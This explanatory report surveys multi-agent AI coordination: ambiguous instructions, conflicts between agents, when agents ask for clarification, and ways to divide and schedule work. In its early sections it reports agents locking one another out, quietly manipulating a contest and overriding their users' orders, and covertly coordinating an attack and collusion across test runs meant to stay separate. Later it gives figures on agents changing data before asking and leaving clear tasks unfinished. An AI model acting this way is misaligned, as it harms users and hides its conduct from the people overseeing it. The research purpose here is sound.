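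Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

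The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Agents can also reach a truce that ignores what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the application fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents gave up the migrations their users had ordered, though no person had chosen Rust over the other languages.

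These agents had clear but incompatible orders, so they didn't misread anything. The experiment shows what agents may do once they have incompatible aims, but it doesn't show how often an ambiguous instruction gives them such aims. Three agents that read one instruction differently would be in a similar position at first, since each would find its work being undone without knowing why. They might resolve the conflict more easily, though, because if they compared orders, they would find that they all had the same one.

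An agent can respond more mildly. *Relic* (2026) recounts an incident reported by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its subagents. Sol told the agents advising it to read files without changing them.

### Where the failure belongs among multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. In *miscoordination*, agents that share a clear objective fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with partly different objectives reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers more than cases where two actions can't both take effect. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers fix prices.

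Semantic misalignment falls between miscoordination and conflict. In the accounts example, all three agents are trying to serve the manager's single objective, which suggests miscoordination. But that objective isn't clear, and once each agent has settled on its own version, they behave like agents with different goals, as in conflict.

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that incompatible readings can make agents fail even when they share a purpose. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers created the difference deliberately and used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so these figures don't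 measure how often agents would develop such a clash by themselves.

Prominent real incidents have mostly had causes other than agents misunderstanding one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three examples. In two of them, the agents cooperated when they should not have. OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face, and copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that should have been separate. In the third, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to Claude subagents.

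The documented cases closer to semantic misalignment are small, like the deleted files, and their causes are less certain. That isn't very reassuring, because a customer list with the wrong cutoff may go unnoticed, whereas an attack on another company attracts an investigation. Anderson also points to a difficulty in training agents to avoid these failures, since agents that readily defer to one another should fight less over a shared server but are also easier to draw into a group's misconduct.

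### Will more capable models settle it themselves?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict, where agents' objectives differ and greater capability may make the outcome worse. The migration experiment gives some reason for optimism even about conflict, since Mythos 5 made peace far more often than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

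Anthropic doesn't conclude that more capable agents cooperate more. The Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and a more capable agent can use force sooner. In another Anthropic experiment, large groups of agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened hundreds of proposed code changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while sharing files with others.

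Results on safety are just as uneven. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. Shen and colleagues had earlier found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 cut the sepsis gap from 15.4 points to 0.7 but left the news gap unchanged. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their numbers don't form a single trend. Still, the Opus 4.5 result did not mean that the sepsis problem was solved, since Opus 4.6 had a large gap on that task.

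Evidence from simpler settings weakly supports the same conclusion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten copies of a model working together when helping had no downside for the helper. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found, across 38 games, that models from different companies and generations were becoming alike in competitive play but not in cooperation. This finding has not been tested in ordinary negotiation.

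Better models will probably settle more of the conflicts they notice, though a company can't assume a model will do so because it is generally capable or did well on a different task. Agents also have to notice the conflict first. The migrating agents had to deal with one another because each kept finding its work replaced. An archiving agent that starts after the deletion gets no such signal, so it has no reason to negotiate.

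## Finding the words that can be read in more than one way

An agent may never notice that another agent has read its instruction differently, so the time to look for differences is before any agent can change anything. A company can do this by having several agents plan the same job separately and comparing what they would do:

1. Give each agent the instruction exactly as it will receive it in the real run, with its usual role and files. Let it read the database but not change it, and don't let the agents see one another's answers.
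2. Ask each agent to restate the task briefly, then to list the first actions that would change something or contact someone, with every date, cutoff and recipient filled in.
3. Work out what each plan would do to the same few sample records.
4. Where the results differ, replace one suspect word with a definition and repeat the exercise. If the difference goes away over several repeats, that word caused it.

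The restatements help a person follow the plans, but they are a poor basis for comparison because two agents can both write "remove inactive accounts before the migration" and mean different cutoffs. Comparing the first action is no better, since all three agents in the accounts example begin by searching the login records.

Suppose those agents plan for four sample accounts, and the emailing agent fills in a cutoff of six months:

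| Last login | Deleting agent | Archiving agent | Emailing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days ago | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 120 days ago | Delete | Leave | Leave |
| 200 days ago | Delete | Leave | Email |
| 400 days ago | Delete | Archive | Email |

The instruction needs to define both "inactive" and "clean up". If the manager defines only "inactive", as a year without a login, all three agents will leave the middle two accounts alone but still disagree about the last one, because "clean up" can be read in more than one way. If the manager defines only "clean up", as archiving, the agents will all archive the last account but disagree about whether to archive the middle two.

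The sample has to include records on which the readings would differ. None of these four accounts belongs to a customer who never logs in but pays every month, so the exercise can't show whether the agents count a payment as activity.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define ambiguity in much the same way for programming. A requirement is ambiguous if two plausible interpretations, $I$ and $I'$, give different outputs for some input $x$:

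$$F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

One of their examples is a request for a program that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. Another keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

In one study, researchers made ambiguous versions of existing programming tasks and had models write five programs for each version. On one set of 164 tasks, two DeepSeek-V3 programs for the same task gave different results on at least one test 7% of the time with the original wording and 17% with the ambiguous wording. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 14% to 28%. Programs can also differ when the wording is clear, for instance because some contain mistakes. The fourth step is therefore to try out a definition of a word before concluding that the word caused the difference.

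Yang and colleagues found that asking a model which words are ambiguous is unreliable, though it would be quicker. Only about half of the requirements the models flagged were ambiguous. On a second set of 164 tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the requirements that contained an ambiguous word, but in 70% of cases it didn't identify what was ambiguous. The newest model they tested dates from January 2025, so current ones may do better.

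### How many agents the exercise needs

If $n$ agents choose independently, and each picks reading $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that they all pick the same one is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = \sum_i p_i^{\,n}$$

If each agent has a 70% chance of choosing one reading and a 30% chance of choosing the other, two agents agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), so a trial with two agents would usually miss the ambiguity. Five agents all agree only 17% of the time, and with nine the chance of missing the ambiguity falls below 5%. If only one agent in twenty would choose the second reading, the company would need 59 agents to get below 5%.

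The longer an instruction is, the more likely agents are to interpret at least one of its terms differently. If agents agree on each of ten terms 95% of the time, and agreement on each term is independent of the others, they agree on all ten only $0.95^{10}$ of the time, or about 60%.

Copies of one model will usually agree more often than this suggests. A model that picks the more common reading for 70% of ambiguous terms may hardly vary on any single term. If its chance of picking that reading of "inactive" is 0.98, five copies will all pick it about 90% of the time. When they do, and the manager meant the other reading, the trial will show perfect agreement even though all five are wrong.

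*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this pattern in models estimating quantities. On three of four sets of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from different models. Removing the average error on each question left the remaining variation between two answers essentially uncorrelated, which means the copies were sampling independently around the same wrong value.

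Using different models helps, though they share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. At least one model was right on 98%, which is a good reason not to settle the trial by a vote, since the one plan that differs may be what the manager wanted. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. This evidence comes from questions with right answers, so applying it to instructions is an inference, but a mixed group of models still looks like a better choice for the trial than copies of one.

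### How far models differ on the same text

In *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking*, Al-Masri (2026) gave five models the same 15 requests for online services that software can call, such as a weather service, and had each model list ten services per request. On average, two models had about five services in common, or 36% of all the services on either list. The models agreed more on well-defined requests, such as weather, than on open-ended ones, such as judging the sentiment of a text. However, models that read a request the same way may still choose different services, because many may be suitable.

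Better evidence comes from models that had to apply the same written rulebook. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed 68–77% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42, which is moderate. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to different interpretations of the specification, not to oversights. For example, one grader accepted a simplified account of how banks assess loans as educational, while another treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

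Zhang and colleagues also used disagreement to find faults in the specification. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and twelve models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. In a random sample, the graders flagged all five OpenAI models' responses to 1.1% of requests. The rate was 5.1% where those five models disagreed strongly, and the researchers found contradictory or unclear principles behind such cases. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often models would diverge on ordinary work.

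A test that looks only for disagreement between models can also miss faults they share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers thought the specification called for presenting any point of view on request.

### When to ask, when to play safe and when to go ahead

After the trial marks a word, further discussion among the agents may not settle its meaning. Heng's observation-aliasing theorem shows that reasoning can't guarantee the right action when two intentions produce the same text and no action suits both. This also holds for a team, because agents that only exchange messages can't learn anything their combined contexts didn't already contain.

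A lookup tool helps only if it can reveal the missing fact. In Heng's experiment, the model had to name the current version of a shared setting without seeing the last event. A tool that could reveal that event brought the score back to 40 out of 40, while the model scored 13 with a tool that couldn't.

In a repeat with 80 new tasks, two Claude models solved every task when told the current version. Without that fact, Opus 5.5 got 13–21 right and Haiku 5.5 got 0–6, while random guessing would get about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong in this test. Copies of Haiku would therefore have agreed with each other on nearly every task and been wrong.

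An agent can go ahead without asking if every plausible reading leads to the same action. For example, 90-day and one-year cutoffs for "inactive" select the same accounts if no account has been idle for between 90 days and a year. The agent can also go ahead if its context rules out all readings but one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* distinguishes ambiguity, a property of the language, from underspecification, where neither the request nor its context settles the meaning. "Inactive" is ambiguous, but an agent with the company's current retention policy may not need to ask what it means, provided the other agents have the same policy.

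If the readings would lead to different actions, the agent should look for a useful step that is acceptable under all of them, such as listing the idle accounts. Archiving the accounts doesn't qualify, even though staff can reverse it, because a customer who accepts the offer couldn't log in. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers, each labelled with the interpretation behind it. The agent could prepare a 90-day list and a one-year list and let the manager choose. This works for anything a person can inspect first, but not for deletions, because the agent can't carry out several and then let the manager pick one.

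A list doesn't finish the job, so at some point the agent has to ask or choose. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve its use of tools. As a rough rule, let $p$ be the chance that the likeliest reading is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong one and $c$ the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile if

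$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and restoring wrongly archived accounts takes ten hours, the expected loss is three hours, which easily justifies taking ten minutes of the manager's time to ask. If the repair takes twenty minutes, the expected loss is six minutes and the agent should go ahead. Deleting customer records can do so much harm that a question is justified even when $p$ is 0.99. Estimating $p$ is difficult, and agreement among copies is a poor guide because they tend to favor the same reading.

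The question also has to offer enough alternatives. Heng shows that with $k$ possible intentions that require different actions, an answer carrying $b$ bits of information can guarantee a success rate of at most $1/\lceil k/2^b \rceil$. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so with three intentions the agent may still have to guess between two. If the manager answers no to "Should I delete them?", the agent still has to choose between archiving and emailing. It would do better to ask which of the three actions the manager wants for accounts unused for a year, and whether to leave more recently used ones alone.

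Asking early matters most when the goal itself is unclear. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed part of an instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. These are the average chances of succeeding at least once in three attempts on one group of tasks:

| When the agent got the missing part | Goal missing | Input details missing |
|---|---|---|
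| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected work | 78% | 46% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal had lost most of its value by the halfway point, and a very late answer about the input seems to have been worse than no answer. The samples are small, with each figure based on at most 28 combinations of task and model. On a set of software repair tasks, however, supplying a missing rule still helped even after 90% of the work.

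Agents find some gaps only once they start exploring. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid several gaps in each task and let agents ask about them. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and run queries, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. The trial therefore gives agents read access, though it will probably still miss gaps that appear only deep in the work.

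### Whether agents ask, and what too many questions cost

A company can't rely on agents to raise these questions themselves. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people reviewed a sample of vague requests, and each judged that at least 96% needed a question before an answer. The model Qwen3.5-27B, when not prompted to ask, asked a question for about 2%. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models often pointed out an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise just answered. The trial may therefore bring out doubts that an agent wouldn't mention during normal work.

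Agents with tools ask more often, but many still act first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran eleven models on ambiguous tasks and found that in 39% of 495 runs the agent changed data before asking anything, while in 57% it asked and changed nothing. Even when agents know that help is available, they often fail to ask for the right thing. Four models in HiL-Bench solved 86–91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to work out what to ask.

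*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, with 48 tasks and over 20,000 runs. When the instruction omitted the rules on what the agent could do, agents completed 78% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But they kept to the unstated rules in only 5% of runs, and no run both finished the task and kept to the rules. Agents seldom asked about such rules, so Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised success only to 3%. When the goal was missing, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to about 37%. A missing goal tends to stop the work, whereas an agent can finish without noticing that a rule is missing. In the accounts example, a manager who forgets to say "don't contact customers" probably shouldn't expect to be asked about it.

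How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model in these tests, mainly because of NullClaw. Agents in that harness asked in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9–11% in the other three. Real use looks somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

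Asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean asking better ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest were about neither. Answers can also mislead agents, as 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, though part of that gap may come from agents asking more questions on harder tasks.

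Agents that ask needless questions can also leave clear tasks unfinished. On the unambiguous tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the share of runs that ended with a question and no result ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed the fewest of these tasks.

Trinh and colleagues score agents in a way that penalises both silence and excess. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps it resolves. The score combines them:

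$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

Telling agents to ask when something is unclear may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to improve its Ask-F1 score, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

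If three agents each ask the manager what "inactive" means, the manager has to answer three times and may give different answers. It's better for one person, or the orchestrator, to collect the questions from the trial, remove any already answered in the company's files, and send the rest to the manager in a single message. The reply should then go into every agent's instructions, including agents that didn't ask.

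## Deciding whether and how to divide the work

Once the manager has said that "inactive" means a year without a login and "clean up" means archiving, one agent can do the whole job with a single query. Two more agents would only add chances to disagree. It is harder to decide whether to divide larger jobs, and in June 2025 two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice on this, one day apart.

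### One agent or several

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for using a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator splitting up the job of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent has to build the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't match.

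Copying the original request to both subagents may not prevent this. In real use, the request is often a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have based its split on something it found with its tools. Yan therefore advised developers to share an agent's full record with the others. But agents working at the same time still can't see each other's next choice, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. Yan's default was a single agent that works through the steps in order and keeps every earlier decision in its context. If the history grows too long, another model can condense it, though Yan admitted this is hard to get right.

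Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argued for using an orchestrator to plan a search and subagents to look into different parts of the question at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system split the search among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

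Some of that gain probably came from doing more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that most comparisons have this problem, because the larger team usually sees more information too. They kept the model, tools and prompt template fixed and compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two of the five differed significantly. However, 100 questions is a small sample, and forecasting an event has little in common with dividing up a large job.

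The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic's subagents only searched, so they could duplicate each other's work but not undo it. Anthropic also said that less of the work in most coding tasks could be done in parallel, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time.

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but that this works best when only one of them writes and the others advise or review. The review agent finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's proposed code changes. It does best when it hasn't seen Devin's context, which is an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Devin can also manage child agents on larger tasks, although the managers tended to give overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well, and to assume that the child agents could see the managers' context.

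Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* now recommends starting with one agent, because several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens on an equivalent task. It gives three reasons to add more: irrelevant material is crowding the agent's context, parts of the job can run in parallel, or different parts need different tools or instructions. Anyone dividing the work also has to allow for a possible *coordination gap*, which is how much worse several agents do than one agent given the whole task.

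### Who splits the task

Agents can sometimes split a task without an orchestrator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Each agent chose its own next problem, usually the most obvious one. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the compiler could build the Linux operating system. For much of the project, a large test suite gave the agents hundreds of separate failures to choose from, so they had little need for an orchestrator.

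Cursor had less success with agents of equal status. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first version relied on a shared file where agents recorded what they were doing. The agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

Cursor then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version in which a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task without talking to the other workers, then sends the planner that assigned the task a report of what it did, any concerns and any departures from the plan.

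Two planners who are unaware of each other can also build the same thing in different ways, which Lin calls *split-brain design* in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor's newer system requires planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to divide the work so that no question is decided in more than one part. Agents record their decisions in shared design documents. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and references in the code carry the result to the code that depends on it.

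Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. These are the results with Grok 4.5 in every role:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Stopped before two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Code packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

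SQL is a language for querying databases, so the three SQL packages suggest that planners had built the same component more than once. The table can't show how much the rules for planners helped, because Cursor also introduced new version-control software, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts and a way to break up overgrown files. Yan cautions that demonstrations like the browser and the compiler have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

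Telling agents to form a hierarchy may not be enough. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some prompts only told the agents to form teams, some listed the teams to form, and some named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Cursor's planners did better, perhaps partly because they had more specific duties than a CEO with no instructions about how to divide the job.

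### Two opposite causes of duplicated effort

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator gave subagents short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. The brief didn't give a period, so the first subagent read it differently from the other two. Those two seem to have read it the same way, but they duplicated each other's work because the brief didn't give them different tasks.

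Agents can also duplicate work because they interpret an instruction differently. If one agent handles "European customers" and counts the UK as part of Europe, while another handles "UK customers", both will process the British accounts. Defining "European" to exclude the UK solves this. When agents already agree on what the instruction means, a clearer definition won't help, and may even increase duplication by removing whatever variation had led them to do different work.

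Copies of one model can make very similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also asked a swarm to work together, with each agent making something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have shared what they learned, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

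Even choosing at random would spread the work better than that. If $n$ agents each pick one of $m$ tasks at random, the expected number of tasks that at least one agent picks is

$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n}\right]$$

If 30 agents each pick one of 30 tasks at random, without seeing each other's choices, they will cover about 19 tasks on average. If they all pick the most obvious task, they will cover only one. To cover all 30, each agent needs its own assignment or a way to see which tasks the others have taken.

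Carlini's team had a way to claim tasks but ran into this problem anyway, because compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one giant task. Every agent reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were not the source of the problem. If it failed, switching more files to GCC narrowed down the cause. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files, although some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those pairs required a further search.

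A company can check for both causes before work starts by asking each agent to list the records or files it is responsible for. If the lists partly overlap, the company needs to define the boundary between them. If the lists are identical, it needs to give the agents separate assignments.

### Where the boundaries should run

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by the context it requires. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the feature's design. When Anthropic split planning, coding, testing and reviewing among different agents, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. One agent can research Asian markets while another researches European markets. Separate agents can also write two parts of a program that have a well-defined *interface*, meaning the names, data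 types, units and other details that must match for the parts to work together. Work that would require constant discussion between agents should stay with one agent.

In the accounts example, giving deletion, archiving and emailing to different agents means all three work on the same records. It would be safer to divide the accounts, perhaps by the last digit of the customer number, so that no two agents change the same account. But this also hides any difference in how the agents read the instruction. If one agent archives its accounts after a year and another deletes its accounts after 90 days, their actions won't conflict and nobody will get an error message, but customers will be treated differently depending on their number. Agents with separate records still need the same definitions, and they also need a control on any budget they share.

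Some newer models avoid conflicts by staying out of each other's work without being told to. In the game experiment, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Part of the difficulty is that this growth raises the number of pairs of agents that could conflict from 45 to 3,160.

Anthropic also measured how far agents worked in the same files. If agent $a$ wrote a proportion $p_{af}$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

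$$S_a = \frac{\sum_f p_{af}\,(1-p_{af})}{\sum_f p_{af}}$$

An agent that never edits a file anyone else has worked on scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Of the models that merged most of their proposals, only Sonnet 5 had a relatively high score. Working in separate files is fine if the parts fit together. However, all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of a good game.

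Fixing the boundaries between agents' work in advance may not always be best. Anthropic compared two approaches to searching 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. In one, 45 agents received the same prompt, shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the other approach, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code.

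Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about three per million). But roughly half of the swarm's findings came from outside the core directories where the independent agents were told to look. When Anthropic counted only the findings in those directories, it judged the two methods comparable for the number of tokens used.

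Both searches found the same 12 vulnerabilities, but the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Free choice let the swarm concentrate on promising places and develop specialities, while assignment sent agents to places the swarm may have passed over. Using both methods seems sensible for a search like this. The swarm's success may not carry over to jobs in which one agent builds on another's work, because in this search an agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't disrupt the others' work.

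### How an agent claims a piece of work

When nobody has assigned the parts in advance, agents need a way to claim them. An old method is the *contract net*, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, developed for programs solving a problem together and demonstrated on a network of sensors. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) set out the main steps:

1. **Announce.** An agent with a task to hand out broadcasts a description of it, with a deadline for bids.
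2. **Bid.** Each agent that receives the announcement decides whether it can do the task, and to what standard and at what price. If it wants the work, it submits a bid.
3. **Award.** The announcing agent chooses a bid and gives that agent the contract.

Awarding each task to one agent prevents agents that read the task the same way from duplicating work. It doesn't prevent misreadings, because each agent bids for the task as it understands it. The company could require every bid to list the records the agent would change. If one bid covers 4,000 accounts and another covers 1,100, the announcing agent has found an ambiguity before any agent changes the database. If copies of one model submit nearly identical bids, the announcing agent needs an arbitrary way to choose between them.

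A *lock* is simpler. In Carlini's project, an agent claimed a task by writing a lock, a small text file named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control program Git made the second choose another. The agent that held the lock did the work, merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the lock.

Locks worked badly for Cursor. Agents held them too long, forgot to release them or changed the shared file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. One reason may be that Cursor's agents all needed the lock on a single coordination file, whereas Carlini's had a separate lock for each task and rarely waited for one another. Cursor then tried *optimistic concurrency control*, in which any agent can read the file but a write fails if the file has changed since that agent last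 read it. This reduced the overhead, but agents still avoided difficult tasks.

A lock based on a task's name also works only if agents use the same name for the task. If one agent claims "parse_if_statement" and another claims "conditional_syntax", both claims succeed and both agents write the same code. The conformity in Anthropic's experiments could help here, because when two copies choose the same name, the second claim fails immediately and that copy can take another task.

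A shared task list avoids the naming problem because agents choose from tasks that someone has already named. Claude Code lets a lead agent run a team this way. According to alexop.dev, each task moves through three states and can depend on other tasks. Agents claim tasks themselves or receive them from the lead, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same one.

An agent that claims a task doesn't reserve the files the task affects. Anthropic's documentation advises users to give each member of a team a different set of files. Its page on agent teams recommends using a single session or subagents for edits to the same file and for work with many dependencies. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that agents working from a shared queue can make incompatible changes without knowing it.

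### Scheduling the work in advance

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats these incompatible changes as a scheduling problem. Each work item $w$ comes with a scope $\sigma(w)$, the set of files it will change, and a set $c(w)$ of the interfaces it relies on. Two items conflict if their scopes overlap:

$$\sigma(w_i)\cap\sigma(w_j)\neq\varnothing$$

An item also has to wait for any other item that changes an interface it relies on. In symbols, $w_j$ has to wait for $w_i$ if

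$$\sigma(w_i)\cap c(w_j)\neq\varnothing$$

Muku's planner works out a schedule before any agent starts:

1. It finds every dependency between items.
2. It makes the first item that changes a file the owner of that file, and marks other items that would change it for reassignment. It also marks items that have to adapt to a changed interface.
3. It orders the merges so that a changed interface comes before anything that relies on it.
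4. It groups items into batches in which no two scopes overlap, so that the agents in a batch can work at the same time.
5. It tells each agent which files it may change, when its work will be merged and what it must adapt to.

Agents working at the same time can't edit the same file if the scopes are accurate, the agents obey them, and no items have circular dependencies. To test the planner, Muku built NP-Bench, a benchmark that merges the agents' work and checks whether the result functions. It compares the planner against no coordination and against a warning that another agent may be changing something relevant.

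In the main test with real agents, one agent changes an invoice field from dollars to whole cents and renames it. Another, working from the old version, writes code to add up invoices. The two files merge without a conflict, but the total is wrong unless the second agent adapts to the new field. The table shows how often the combined work succeeded:

| Test | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
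|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Invoice change, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Invoice change, Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Invoice change, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

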